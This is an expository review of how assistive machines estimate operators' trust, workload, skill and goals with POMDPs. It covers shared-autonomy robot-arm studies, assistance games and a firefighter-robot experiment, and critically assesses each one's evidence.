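Suppose trust and workload are independent and each equally likely to be high or low. An operator with high trust refuses advice 10% of the time when workload is low and 50% when it is high. For an operator with low trust, the rates are 70% when workload is low and 80% when it is high. After one refusal, the probability of low trust is 71%. It falls to 62% if the workload then turns out to be high, and rises to 88% if it turns out to be low. The machine therefore needs a joint belief over trust and workload, because separate beliefs would not capture this dependence.

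Akash and colleagues built a system of this kind in 2020 for a reconnaissance task with an automated decision aid. As Jeevanandam and Jain describe it, the POMDP estimates discrete levels of trust and workload together, from whether people follow the advice and how long they take to respond. It also accounts for how much information the aid displays.

Jeevanandam and Jain's own study indicates how accurate such estimates are now. In their driving simulator, 20 participants could let the car drive itself or take over at any time. Construction zones made parts of the route harder. Once a second, the software recorded whether the driver was relying on the automation. At some stops, drivers also rated their trust, workload and perceived risk of an accident.

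Their method keeps a set of values that the hidden state could have, rather than a probability distribution. Prediction expands the set by the largest change the model allows, and each observation removes the values that don't fit. If no values remain, the model must be wrong, and the program refits it at the next rating. A Bayesian filter has no such built-in check, because it normally rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

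The researchers fitted a separate model to the first part of each person's drive and tested it on the rest. They excluded two people who crashed and three who never changed their reliance in the first part, because the method can't learn what makes someone switch without examples of switching. Of the 14 drivers in the results table, 11 had at least 75% of their later ratings consistent with the estimated set, while two had only half. Most of these percentages are multiples of 25, so they are probably based on about four ratings per person.

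A high percentage also means little if the set is large. One driver's ratings were all consistent with a set that covered only 0.4% of the possible values on average. Another driver's ratings were also all consistent, but with a set that covered 38%.

The set method's estimates predicted reliance fairly well. Given one moment when a driver was relying on the automation and one when they weren't, the method would rank the two correctly about 74% of the time when predicting 15 seconds ahead and 82% at 60 seconds. The figures for a particle filter, a probabilistic method, were 72% and 76%. Results varied a lot between drivers, and the comparison put the particle filter at a disadvantage because its random errors had standard deviations equal to the set method's maximum errors, so about a third of them would have exceeded those limits.

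Current methods can estimate these states well enough to improve predictions for many people, but they need ratings from each person and fail for some. The simulated automation in the study never made a mistake, so the results can't show how well the method would track trust after a failure.

### Skill

Skill usually changes more slowly than trust or workload, but it can be just as hard to observe. In *Modeling User Expertise for Choosing Levels of Shared Autonomy*, Milliken and Hollinger modelled people driving a simulated robot around obstacles. Their POMDP has four states, one for each combination of driver (beginner or expert) and map (easy or hard). After each map, the machine updates its belief based on whether the driver hit no obstacles, a few or many, then chooses one of four controllers. One gives no help, one limits acceleration, and the other two slow the robot down and steer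 it away from obstacles. They set all the model's probabilities by hand.

Milliken and Hollinger tested the model in a pilot with two new users and one experienced user, who each drove through eight maps four times. The results only weakly support the abstract's description of the skill modelling as successful. The experienced user was always the fastest but hit many obstacles at first, and the machine's belief about them followed much the same course as its belief about one of the new users. Milliken and Hollinger conclude that collisions aren't enough to identify an expert, and they planned to add completion time and steadiness of control.

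Assistance also makes skill harder to judge. A driver who hits nothing while the software steers around obstacles hasn't shown much skill. The observation probability O(s′, a, o) therefore depends on the machine's action a. Without that dependence, the machine may classify the driver as an expert, withdraw its help, detect more collisions, and then reclassify the driver as a beginner.

### Learning the probabilities from recordings

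If the recordings included the hidden state, designers could estimate the probabilities by counting. For example, they could divide the number of warnings during good performance by the number of steps with good performance. Because the state is hidden, they use expectation maximisation (EM), which replaces these counts with expected counts. For models like the one in the delivery study, this method is also called the Baum–Welch algorithm.

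The program starts with guesses for all the probabilities and then repeats two steps:

1. **Expectation:** It uses the whole recording to calculate how likely each hidden state was at each moment, and how likely each change of state was.
2. **Maximisation:** It treats those probabilities as fractional counts and calculates new transition and observation probabilities from them.

The first step can use later evidence, which a live machine doesn't have. In the detector example, the probability of good performance after one warning was 0.58. If the next two readings report good performance, the program raises its estimate for that earlier moment to 0.79, so the first warning adds 0.79 to the count of false alarms and 0.21 to the count of correct warnings. If two more warnings follow instead, the estimate falls to 0.35.

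Each round makes the recordings at least as probable under the model, but the program can get stuck on a solution that is better only than similar ones, so designers usually try several starting guesses. Good results can also take a lot of data. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, prove that a version of EM gets close to the correct values if it starts near them and has enough recordings. In their simulated test, it used 80,000 recordings of 200 steps each, plus 25,000 for preparation, and removed about 58% of the initial error. That model had 25 hidden states, so a two-state model should need far fewer recordings, but the firefighter study had only 72 missions.

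EM fits hidden states to the recordings without using a designer's definition of "trust" or "skill". Swapping the two states' labels along with their probabilities fits the data equally well. More importantly, the states may reflect something else. If one participant always sends the robot because they find driving tedious and another always drives because they enjoy it, a model fitted to their pooled data could represent the difference as lasting high and low trust.

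Designers can check a label against evidence they didn't use for fitting. Mangalindan and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust after every trial and found that the median estimated probability of high trust rose with the ratings. This supports their interpretation, although they averaged both measures over three trials, and medians can hide large errors for individuals.

Asking people to report trust directly doesn't guarantee a sensible model either. In Williams and colleagues' fitted model for the pessimistic group, finding survivors faster than usual lowers trust. The model may still predict these people's reports, but a designer who relied on the usual meaning of trust would expect the opposite effect. When a system chooses how to help, how well a hidden state predicts the operator's actions matters more than whether it has the right name. The name matters when designers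 use it to justify an action, such as explaining more to operators whose "trust" is low.

### How errors in the model reach the learned reward

The machine may also need its belief to learn the operator's priorities. Suppose operators compare recordings of missions and dislike those in which the team performed badly for a long time. No recording shows this directly, so the machine has to estimate the number of bad steps from its belief. Zolnouri and Cayci show how an error in the learned POMDP then spreads:

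1. Wrong transition or observation probabilities give the machine a wrong belief at each step.
2. The wrong beliefs add up to wrong features for each recording, such as the number of bad steps.
3. The machine compares the operator's choices with those features and estimates the wrong reward weights.

The detector example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the detector is right 80% of the time, but the machine's model uses 67%. One recording has three warnings and another has three reports of good performance. The expected difference between them is 2.19 bad steps under the correct model, but the machine calculates 1.39. If operators prefer the recording with the good reports 80% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a true weight of 0.63 per bad step, while the machine estimates 1.00. More comparisons of the same two recordings would reduce the machine's uncertainty without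 correcting this error.

Errors in the belief can also build up over time, because each update starts from the previous belief. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the build-up is limited if the hidden state changes readily enough. Their condition uses two measures of overlap:

- κ_P is the smallest overlap between the predictions for the next state from any two current states. It is 0 if two current states can never lead to the same next state, and 1 if the current state makes no difference.
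- κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the observations that any two states produce. It is 1 if the observations say nothing about the state.

The condition is

α = (1 − κ_P) × (4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

If it holds, the average error in the belief is at most 1/(1 − α) times the error that the wrong model can add in one step. In one of Zolnouri and Cayci's examples, α is 0.88, so the limit is about eight times the one-step error.

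The two-state detector example doesn't meet the condition. With κ_P = 0.2 and κ_Φ = 0.66, α is 1.62. To meet it, each state would have to persist with a probability below about 0.75, instead of 0.9. A more accurate detector would make the requirement stricter, because its readings would overlap less. The delivery-robot model doesn't meet the condition either, and a slowly changing variable such as skill is even less likely to. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for many of the operator variables that matter most. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so errors in these models don't necessarily grow out of control. In the example with the wrong detector accuracy, the error in the belief is 0.17, 0.23 and 0.19 after the three warnings.

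When the condition holds, Zolnouri and Cayci's limit on the error in the reward weights has three parts:

| Source of error | How it can shrink |
|---|---|
| Sampling: the machine has seen a limited number of comparisons | In proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons |
| Model: the machine's beliefs are wrong | With a more accurate POMDP |
| Regularisation: a small adjustment that keeps the calculation stable | With a smaller adjustment, which the proof allows only if the beliefs are more accurate |

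Collecting more comparisons reduces only the sampling error. With the adjustment Zolnouri and Cayci choose, the other two parts shrink roughly with the square root of the belief error, so halving them requires cutting the belief error to about a quarter. A designer who already has many comparisons may therefore gain more from measuring the detector's accuracy properly.

The limit is too loose to be used to estimate how many comparisons a real mission needs, because it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the recordings. With Zolnouri and Cayci's test settings, lengthening the recordings from 10 steps to 40, to match the 40 sites in the search mission, would make the sampling part of the limit about 300 times larger. The theory also assumes that operators judge recordings as if they had the beliefs of an observer with the correct model, but the misinformed operators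 described earlier do not judge them that way.

Zolnouri and Cayci tested each part of the chain separately, using only simulated data. To test the beliefs, they took models that met the condition and changed their parameters by known amounts. The error in the belief rose at first and then levelled off, as the theorem predicts. For the EM test, they kept only five models, all of which had passed checks for the conditions that the proof needs. They say this shows that the method can work in such cases but doesn't measure how often such cases occur.

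In the reward test, the researchers added belief errors of a chosen size to the features and generated preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula. They didn't learn a POMDP or update any beliefs. The error in the weights fell as the number of comparisons rose from 10 to 50,000, and was generally larger when the belief error was larger. These results agree with the theory, but no test traced the errors from recordings to the estimated weights. The theory also covers only recorded missions. In a live mission, a wrong belief can change the machine's help, which changes what the operator does and what the machine observes next.

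## Choosing how to assist while uncertain

The machine often has to help while it is still unclear what the operator wants, and some of its actions also provide information about the operator. A POMDP policy accounts for both the help and the information when choosing an action.

### What a question is worth

Suppose an operator is steering a robot arm towards object A or object B, and the machine gives A a probability of 0.6. The machine can commit to one object, with a penalty of 2 if it is the right one and 9 if it isn't. It can take a course that is useful for both, such as moving forward while both objects lie ahead, with a penalty of 4. It can also ask the operator, which adds a penalty of 1 and reveals the goal, and then commit.

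| Plan | Cost if the operator wants A | Cost if the operator wants B | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to A | 2 | 9 | 4.8 |
| Commit to B | 9 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Take the middle course | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask, then commit | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Asking has the lowest expected cost, although the question itself doesn't move the arm. A POMDP captures this by adding two terms:

expected cost of an action = immediate cost + γ × (average of the lowest expected cost from each belief the action may lead to)

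Asking has an immediate cost of 1. Either answer makes the machine certain, after which the lowest cost is 2, so the total is 3 with no discounting (γ = 1). Without asking, the lowest cost is 4, so a perfect answer is worth up to 2.

An unreliable answer is less useful. If operators answer wrongly 10% of the time, perhaps because they are busy, asking and then committing leads to an average loss of 3.7. If they are wrong more than one time in seven, the machine should take the middle course instead.

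A rule that waits for 80% confidence in a single goal would give no help here, even though the middle course is useful whichever object the operator wants. The 80% threshold is also arbitrary. If b is the probability that the operator wants a given object, committing to that object has an expected loss of 9 − 7b. The machine should commit once b exceeds 0.71 if it can't ask the operator, or 0.86 if it can.

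### Exact and approximate solutions

Each row of the table is a complete plan whose expected cost changes linearly with the belief. The best plan for a given belief is the one with the lowest expected cost. An exact solver finds every plan that is best for some belief.

Longer missions have too many plans for this, because a plan must specify an action for every sequence of observations. If the machine in the search mission chooses between two recommendations and observes only whether the operator accepts, five sites allow about 2.1 billion plans, and for ten sites the number has 308 digits. Exact solvers discard plans that are never best, but the number that remains can still grow too quickly. Javdani and colleagues cite a result by Fern and Tadepalli that choosing optimally is PSPACE-complete even for an assistant whose suggestions the user only accepts or rejects. No efficient algorithm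 is known for any PSPACE-complete problem. Fern and Tadepalli also showed that a simple greedy policy falls short of the optimum by a bounded amount in that setting, so an approximate solution can still be good.

Point-based solvers save work by ignoring beliefs that are unlikely to come up. SARSOP, which Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee published in 2008, starts from the initial belief and simulates promising actions to collect beliefs that a good policy would probably reach. At each belief, it finds the best plan that starts with a single action and continues with a plan it already has. It keeps that plan's line, which may also be useful for nearby beliefs. SARSOP tracks upper and lower limits on the best possible value and stops when they are close enough at the initial belief. All of this can happen before the mission, so during the mission the machine only has to update its belief and look up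 the best plan.

POMCP, a tree-search method that Silver and Veness published in 2010, plans during the mission instead. It draws a possible hidden state from the belief, such as an operator who wants A, and simulates a series of actions and responses. It repeats this many times and records each action's average result after each sequence of observations. It simulates actions that have done well more often, but still tries the others occasionally. It then takes the best first action, observes the operator's real response and searches again from there.

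POMCP needs only a simulator that can generate the next state, observation and cost. A designer who has built simulated missions already has most of this, but still has to add a model of the operator. A weakness of POMCP is that it rarely simulates unlikely cases. An operator type with a probability of 1% appears in about ten of a thousand simulations, which may be too few to estimate the cost of a rare but serious mistake.

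Planning with the whole belief can be worth the effort. Javdani and colleagues report that Bandyopadhyay and colleagues used SARSOP to plan around pedestrians whose destinations were unknown. Their planner avoided pedestrians better than one that used only each pedestrian's most likely destination. But Javdani and colleagues' own robot arm needed a faster method that could handle continuous positions and commands.

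### Assuming the answer will arrive by itself

They chose QMDP, a method that Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling proposed in 1995 and that is also known as hindsight optimisation. It calculates what each action would cost if the machine knew the goal, then averages over the belief:

Q(b, a) = sum over all goals g of b(g) × Q_g(a)

Here Q_g(a) is the cost of taking action a and then acting optimally for goal g. The machine needs to solve only one ordinary MDP per goal. In effect, QMDP assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. This is the best possible case, so the method never overestimates the lowest achievable cost. In the example it estimates 2, the cost of committing to the right object, while the true minimum is 3.

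QMDP still selects the question in the example, because it estimates the cost of asking as 1 + 2 = 3. This choice is right only because asking does resolve the uncertainty, as QMDP assumes every action will. Suppose the machine can also wait at a cost of 0.5 and learns nothing by waiting. QMDP estimates the cost of waiting as 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, which is less than 3, so the machine waits. Its belief is still 0.6 afterwards, so it repeats the calculation and keeps waiting forever. Waiting once and then asking actually costs 3.5. Any uninformative action that costs less than 1 would have the same effect.

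This matters less if the operator's inputs are frequent and informative enough to reveal the goal. Suppose the operator moves the joystick during each wait, and the movement points to the right object 90% of the time. The QMDP machine then waits 1.6 times on average before committing, and the total cost is 3.1, almost as good as asking. If the movement is right only 75% of the time, the machine waits about four times and the total cost rises to 4.5, which is worse than the middle course.

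A joystick user usually meets this condition. Javdani and colleagues also point out that a robot arm that deliberately gathered information would move to wherever the user's inputs for different goals would differ most. Earlier research suggests that people find it frustrating when a machine treats them as a source of answers. QMDP does not deliberately gather information, which is therefore an advantage as well as a limitation.

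QMDP is less suitable for a recommender in the search mission, because acceptances reveal so little about the operator's priorities. At sites where the two options are about equally good, a policy that valued information might give whichever advice would make the operator's response most informative. QMDP places no value on information, so it would never choose advice for this reason.

### Helping with several goals at once

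To calculate Q_g quickly, Javdani and colleagues assume that the user will stop giving input and the robot will finish the task alone. Each step has a constant penalty while the gripper is far from the object and a smaller one as it gets close. The arm therefore moves towards all the objects in proportion to their probabilities. It can help immediately if the objects lie in the same direction, but if they lie in opposite directions, the pulls cancel out until the user's inputs make one object more probable.

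The software infers the goal from the user's inputs, not from the arm's path. If it used the path, its own assistance towards goal A would count as evidence that the user wanted A, and it would infer a goal the user had never indicated.

In the 2015 study, Javdani and colleagues compared this method with blending that assisted only towards the most likely object. Ten people with robotics experience used two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup once with each method. They were significantly faster and used significantly less joystick input with the POMDP method.

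Even so, participants leaned towards blending, with an average of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the POMDP method). When asked whether they would like to use each system, they gave blending 4.9 out of 7 and the POMDP method 4.1. With ten people, neither difference was statistically significant, but participants felt significantly more in control with blending. One disliked the feeling that the robot had "a mind of its own". The robot's cost function already penalized departing from the user's command, but this wasn't enough to preserve the feeling of control.

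Some participants who liked the POMDP method let the robot do most of the task and used the joystick only to correct it. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the assistance, even when the robot would have moved the same way had it known their goal. This suggests that they disagreed with how the robot approached the object and not only with its choice of object, a problem that a more accurate belief about their goals wouldn't have solved.

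The 2018 paper by Javdani and colleagues added a harder task. Participants used a two-axis joystick to line up a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, so they had to keep switching modes. Each participant made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, the POMDP method and full autonomy. The researchers recruited 23 people and analysed data from 22.

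The POMDP method was significantly faster than direct control and blending, and led to more successful attempts. Eight of the 22 participants never had to switch modes with it. Blending wasn't significantly better than direct control in success rate, time or mode switches. It assisted during only 31% of the task, because its confidence took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the level needed to start. By then, users had already done the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards, which all three bites required. Helping with that turn would have been a middle course like the one in the example, but the confidence rule prevented it.

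This time participants ranked the POMDP method significantly above blending, although they again felt less in control with it. Task difficulty may explain the change, since people have more reason to give up control when operating the robot is hard. But the two studies also used different participants, robots and joysticks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of difficulty.

Full autonomy was the fastest method, but participants ranked it below direct control on average, although the difference was not significant. It chose the bite itself, and one participant complained that it ignored the marshmallow they wanted. With the POMDP method, when the camera misjudged a bite's position, the arm kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the user tried to correct it. The method modeled uncertainty about which bite the user wanted but treated the bites' positions as known, so it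 could not interpret the user's resistance as evidence of a camera error.

The 2018 paper also tested the gift-wrapping task, with 28 participants. The comparison system picked a box for the robot once it was 50% confident about the user's choice, and then ignored any change in the user's plan. With the POMDP method, people spent less time waiting and less time with a hand within 8 centimetres of the robot's. Total completion times were mixed, partly because a system that commits to one box can use a better motion planner.

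### Training inference and assistance together

Javdani and colleagues first specify how users behave, then plan with the resulting belief. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues train the belief and the assistance policy together. Their system, BRACE, blends the person's command with that of an expert program. A neural network sets the expert's share from the current state, the full belief over goals and nearby constraints such as obstacles.

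The inference part starts as an ordinary Bayesian model with a softmax-like formula for the person's inputs. Farhadi and colleagues first fit it to 1,968 cursor movements with known goals. It then identified the right goal 75% of the time when a movement was a quarter complete and 91% at the halfway point. The assistance network then learns by reinforcement learning, and the rewards also adjust the inference part. If a belief leads to badly timed help, training changes how the system forms that belief.

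Twelve people tested BRACE by steering a cursor past obstacles to a target. They also did the task with no assistance, with an assistance level they set themselves, and with two learned systems. One, DQN, learns from rewards without a separate estimate of the goal. The other, IDA, steps in only when it estimates that the expert's action is better than the person's.

| Method | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|
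| No assistance | 72.1% | 8.44 s |
| Assistance level set by the user | 86.8% | 4.50 s |
| DQN | 89.8% | 5.62 s |
| IDA | 92.5% | 5.07 s |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 s |

The paper reports that BRACE improved success by 36.3% over no assistance and 6.3% over the best existing method. These are relative improvements, equal to 26.2 and 5.8 percentage points. The other two tests simulated the person as well as the robot. With a two-jointed arm, BRACE reached 4.8 targets a minute, against 3.7 for IDA. In a task with three similar bins, it placed an object correctly 86% of the time, against 74% for DQN and 68% for IDA.

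None of these tests compared BRACE with a POMDP planner, so they don't show that training the two parts together works better than planning with a good model. The best evidence for joint training is a comparison in which the researchers froze the inference part after its initial fitting. Success was 81.5%, compared with 94.9% for joint training. However, the frozen version took 4.13 seconds on average, slightly longer than the 3.96 seconds of a version that treated all goals as equally likely. If the test conditions were the same, the frozen version's fairly accurate belief saved no time, so some of the gain from joint training may come from fixing a mismatch between that belief and the controller.

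The theory supports less than the paper claims. Under one theorem, the best level of assistance falls as uncertainty about the goal rises, but the proof assumes that help suits the true goal better than it suits the goals on average. Turning the fork downwards suits every goal equally, so the theorem gives no reason to assist less with that movement.

The formula printed in Farhadi and colleagues' second theorem compares a policy that uses the full belief with one that knows the goal, though they present it as the advantage over acting on the most likely goal. If the machine can't ask in the earlier example, this gap is 4 − 2 = 2, while the advantage over committing to the most likely object is only 4.8 − 4 = 0.8. The formula also doesn't show whether inference and assistance should be trained together.

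Other current designs also reduce their help when the goal is unclear. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) infer the goal from the operator's gaze and joystick movements. Their controller minimises a weighted sum of the distance from the operator's commanded position and the distances from the possible goals. The operator's command is weighted by the entropy of the belief about the goal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the goals share the remaining weight. Two goals with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would share a weight of only 0.03, while goals with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would share 0.53.

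The entropy rule avoids abrupt switches of authority, but like an 80% rule, it gives almost no help at 0.6, even if both objects lie straight ahead. It still worked well when 20 people used it to pick items out of a container. Compared with two existing controllers that set authority by distance, it reduced retrieval time by at least 61% and operator input by at least 60%. Participants also rated it highly for control and predictability. The distance-based controllers didn't use gaze, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the entropy rule and how much from better information about the goal.

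### Letting operators see the belief

If an arm starts moving towards two objects at once, its user can't tell whether it has inferred the right goal. Some of the discomfort in the studies by Javdani and colleagues may come from this uncertainty rather than from the loss of control. The interface in the BRACE cursor test displayed the inferred goal and the current level of assistance, and Farhadi and colleagues attribute much of their participants' satisfaction to this display.

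Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested such displays by keeping the inference and blending the same and changing only what users saw or heard. In the simpler displays, a box on a screen marked the inferred object, or a voice named it. The detailed versions gave probabilities for several objects. The 25 participants also tried the system without a display and drove the arm without assistance. Their tasks were to put groceries on shelves and then sort recycling from a more cluttered table.

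All four displays significantly increased the share of time that the machine's inferred goal was correct. They also reduced the number of times the inferred goal changed. Because the inference was identical, the displays must have worked by changing how people used the joystick. People who could see a mistake presumably corrected it sooner or made their next movement clearer. Showing the full set of probabilities had no significant advantage over showing only the most likely goal.

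Trust improved less consistently. It rose significantly only with the simple visual display in the sorting task, from an average of 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. Participants' preferences also depended on the task. For shelving, 52% liked the detailed visual display best, but for sorting only 16% did, and 48% chose the simple one. Few people liked hearing probabilities read out while steering.

A designer who wants to display percentages should check that they are accurate. BRACE adjusts its belief to improve the help, so the goals it rates at 70% may not be correct 70% of the time.

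A robot can also reveal its belief through the way it moves. In Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), *Legible Shared Autonomy*, the robot gives up some efficiency to make its inferred goal obvious. The software scores each possible movement by its progress towards that goal, plus a legibility term:

legibility = log P(movement | inferred goal) − log P(movement | most easily confused alternative)

The probabilities come from the same kind of softmax model the robot uses to interpret the user. If two objects lie close together, the best movement by this measure swings slightly away from the wrong one. The user's share of control is 60% by default and falls towards 20% as the robot becomes more confident and gets closer to the object. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes full control.

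Liu and colleagues tested this with 20 people in a two-dimensional simulation, pausing each attempt halfway. With ordinary assistance, participants thought the robot had understood them in 38% of attempts and correctly named its inferred goal in 54%, about the rate expected from guessing between two objects. With a moderate weight on legibility, both figures were 96%. A higher weight raised both to 99%, but some participants found the robot too assertive.

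In a second test, 15 people used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible movement reduced their joystick effort by 27% but increased the average time from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Participants rated it more intuitive, at 8.25 out of 10 compared with 5.08. For a user who finds a joystick tiring, the reduced effort is probably worth an extra second. In the search mission, whether it is worth the delay would depend on how much weight the operator gives to time.

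Both studies show that people cooperate better with a machine whose inferred goal they can see. They provide weaker evidence about whether people mind giving up authority. Liu and colleagues also didn't test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. As they acknowledge, clear movement would expose the mistake, but the robot would have most of the control, so the user might find the mistake harder to correct.

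### Assistance games

Once operators can see the machine's beliefs, they have a reason to act in ways that inform it, but most of the models so far leave this out. Javdani and colleagues, for example, assume that users behave as if they were getting no help, though they note that Nikolaidis and colleagues have modelled users who adapt to the robot.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) models the interaction between a human and a robot as a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. Both players act and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a prior over possible rewards and learns from what the human does. The human's best strategy may include teaching, and the robot's may include asking or waiting to be taught.

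Games in which each player has private information are generally much harder to solve than POMDPs, because each player has to consider what the other believes about them. In an assistance game, only the human has private information, and both players observe the state and each other's actions. The human can therefore work out the robot's belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to reduce the game to a POMDP.

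The reduction uses an imaginary coordinator who knows only what both the human and the robot know. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "refuse this advice if your health weight is 0.8, and accept it if the weight is 0.2". The human applies the rule to their own priorities, and the coordinator learns something about those priorities from the resulting action. The hidden state is the human's priorities and the mission state. The human and robot can play optimally using only the current mission state and the robot's belief.

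The resulting POMDP can still be large. With two possible decisions and ten candidate values of w, the human could follow any of 1,024 rules. In 2018, Malik and colleagues found a more efficient calculation that avoids searching through all the rules and also works for some models of imperfectly rational people.

An example from the original paper shows why teaching can matter. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot knows only that θ is between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

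Suppose θ is 0.49. If only their own turn counted, the person should make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would then infer that the person prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total value of 46.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The person therefore gains about 4 overall by giving up 0.02 on the first turn instead of simply demonstrating what they like.

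The same reasoning could mislead a machine whose operator isn't trying to teach. The 2016 solution assumes that the human knows their own reward, chooses optimally, keeps track of the robot's belief and follows the strategy the robot expects. An operator who triples every threat the drone reports, or who accepts advice because they are too busy to consider it, doesn't fit these assumptions. The solution also assumes that the human and robot share a reward, which excludes a machine that bases its advice on its designer's priorities instead of the operator's.

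For years, researchers solved assistance games only in simple settings. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) applied the idea to Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. The assistant helps a person build a structure without knowing what it should look like when finished. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, far too many to list with a probability for each.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining tree search with a neural network. AssistanceZero's network also predicts the person's next actions and the rewards, so the search can account for what the person might want. It outperformed both imitation learning and reinforcement learning without planning. In a test with real players, they needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings when it helped them.

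That result counters the objection that assistance games can't scale beyond toy problems. The approach relies on an accurate learned model of how people act, so it doesn't need them to play the optimal teaching strategy. Uncertainty is also easier to handle in Minecraft, because every block the person places is evidence about the goal and the assistant's wrong blocks are easy to remove. In the search mission, the machine gets far less evidence, and its mistakes could lead to injuries that nobody can undo.

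## What goes wrong when the operator changes

A model learned from one group of operators is useful only if it also fits the next operator. Four parts of the model may not fit, as these examples from the search mission show.

| Part of the model | What may change | Effect on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | The new operator has a health weight of 0.9, while earlier operators averaged 0.6 | Its first recommendations are wrong, but the operator's decisions gradually correct its belief about w |
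| Choice model | The new operator follows advice without thinking 90% of the time instead of 50% | It becomes more certain of a wrong w as it sees more decisions |
| Link between signals and hidden states | The new operator's heart rate hardly changes under a heavy workload | It misjudges workload throughout the mission |
| Simulator | The real armoured robot sometimes fails to protect the team | It misjudges the results of its advice, even if it understands the operator perfectly |

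Bayesian IRL treats w as unknown, so it can recover from a poor guess about a new operator's priorities unless the prior rules out the right value. Designers usually fix the other three parts before the mission, and the machine then can't correct them.

### The Firefighter Robot Game

Drougard, Chanel and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed-initiative mission planning considering human operator state estimation based on physiological sensors*, designed this game to test whether a machine can help by monitoring its operator. They wanted the mission to put people under strain. It ends early if the robot runs out of battery or overheats, and the tap that refills the water tank tends to slide out of position.

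The data on the first group of operators came from Chanel, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Mixed-Initiative Human–Robot Interaction*, who recorded the heart activity, gaze and actions of the 18 operators during their 72 missions. A program switched the alarms at random as well as the robot's mode. Angelotti and colleagues turned these recordings into a policy in five steps:

1. They labelled every ten-second window in the highest-scoring quarter of missions as good performance, and every window in the lowest-scoring quarter as bad performance.
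2. They trained four classifiers, one for each combination of robot mode and alarm setting, to predict the label from 17 measurements. These included heart rate, heart-rate variability, gaze, key presses, burning trees and water levels.
3. They built a POMDP with the classifiers' error rates as its observation probabilities. Expectation maximisation on the middle half of the missions gave the probabilities that performance would change. The reward in each state was the average number of fires put out per window.
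4. They solved the POMDP with SARSOP for six discount factors, which gave them a set of candidate policies.
5. They generated 10,000 versions of the POMDP with slightly different error rates, simulated every candidate in each version, and kept the policy with the highest value-at-risk.

A policy's value-at-risk at level q is the score it falls below in a fraction q of its runs. Angelotti and colleagues set q to 0.5, which is the median score, so their choice wasn't especially cautious. At q = 0.25 they would have picked a different policy, whose lower quartile in simulation was 13.6 fires, compared with 12.0 for the one they chose.

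Because the labels describe whole missions, the classifiers may have learned to recognise good players instead of periods of good performance. The fitted model is consistent with this. In manual mode with the alarms on, bad performance continues into the next window 92% of the time and good performance 96% of the time.

Based on the model's rewards, switching modes also seems to offer little benefit. With the alarms on, a team that is performing well puts out 0.74 fires per window in manual mode and 0.49 in automatic mode. A struggling team puts out 0.29 in manual mode and 0.33 in automatic mode. If only the next window counted, the machine should take over when the probability of good performance drops below 0.15. Even a team that struggled for the full ten minutes would put out fewer than three more fires as a direct result of automatic mode.

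### Results with 26 new operators

The new operators each played four missions, one with each of four policies, in varying order. One was the POMDP policy and another was the random switching that had produced the training data. For the third, Angelotti and colleagues treated the classifiers' output as the true state and solved an MDP. To their surprise, the resulting policy always left the robot in manual mode. The fourth always kept it in automatic mode.

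| Policy | Mean fires put out | Standard deviation | Minimum | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, first group | 22.1 | 10.0 | 1 | 26.5 | 36 |
| Random, new operators | 17.9 | 9.6 | 4 | 20.0 | 32 |
| MDP (always manual) | 22.7 | 7.6 | 6 | 22.5 | 39 |
| POMDP | 23.4 | 5.7 | 14 | 24.0 | 37 |
| Always automatic | 25.6 | 5.0 | 9 | 27.0 | 32 |

Both learned policies scored significantly higher than random switching, but the difference between them wasn't significant. The MDP policy, which ignores the operator, scored 4.8 more fires than random switching, and the POMDP policy scored 5.5 more. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that random switching is harmful than that monitoring the operator helps.

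The best sign for the POMDP policy is its worst mission score of 14, compared with 6 for the MDP policy. Angelotti and colleagues suggest that constant manual control suits people who are comfortable with multitasking, while others perform very poorly under it. This is plausible and consistent with the smaller standard deviation, but each minimum comes from a single mission.

Random switching scored 4.2 fewer fires with the new operators than with the first group. Angelotti and colleagues report this difference as significant, but their test statistic puts the p-value only just below 5%. The test also treats the first group's 72 missions as independent, although only 18 people played them. Whatever caused the gap, the new operators had to play the baseline too. Compared only with the first group's scores, the POMDP policy would have seemed to gain 1.3 fires instead of 5.5.

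The recruitment also weakens the result a little. A preliminary calculation gave a minimum of 30 participants, but recruitment stopped at 26, when the experiment's estimated power reached 0.95. If that estimate used the results so far, stopping then made a significant result more likely.

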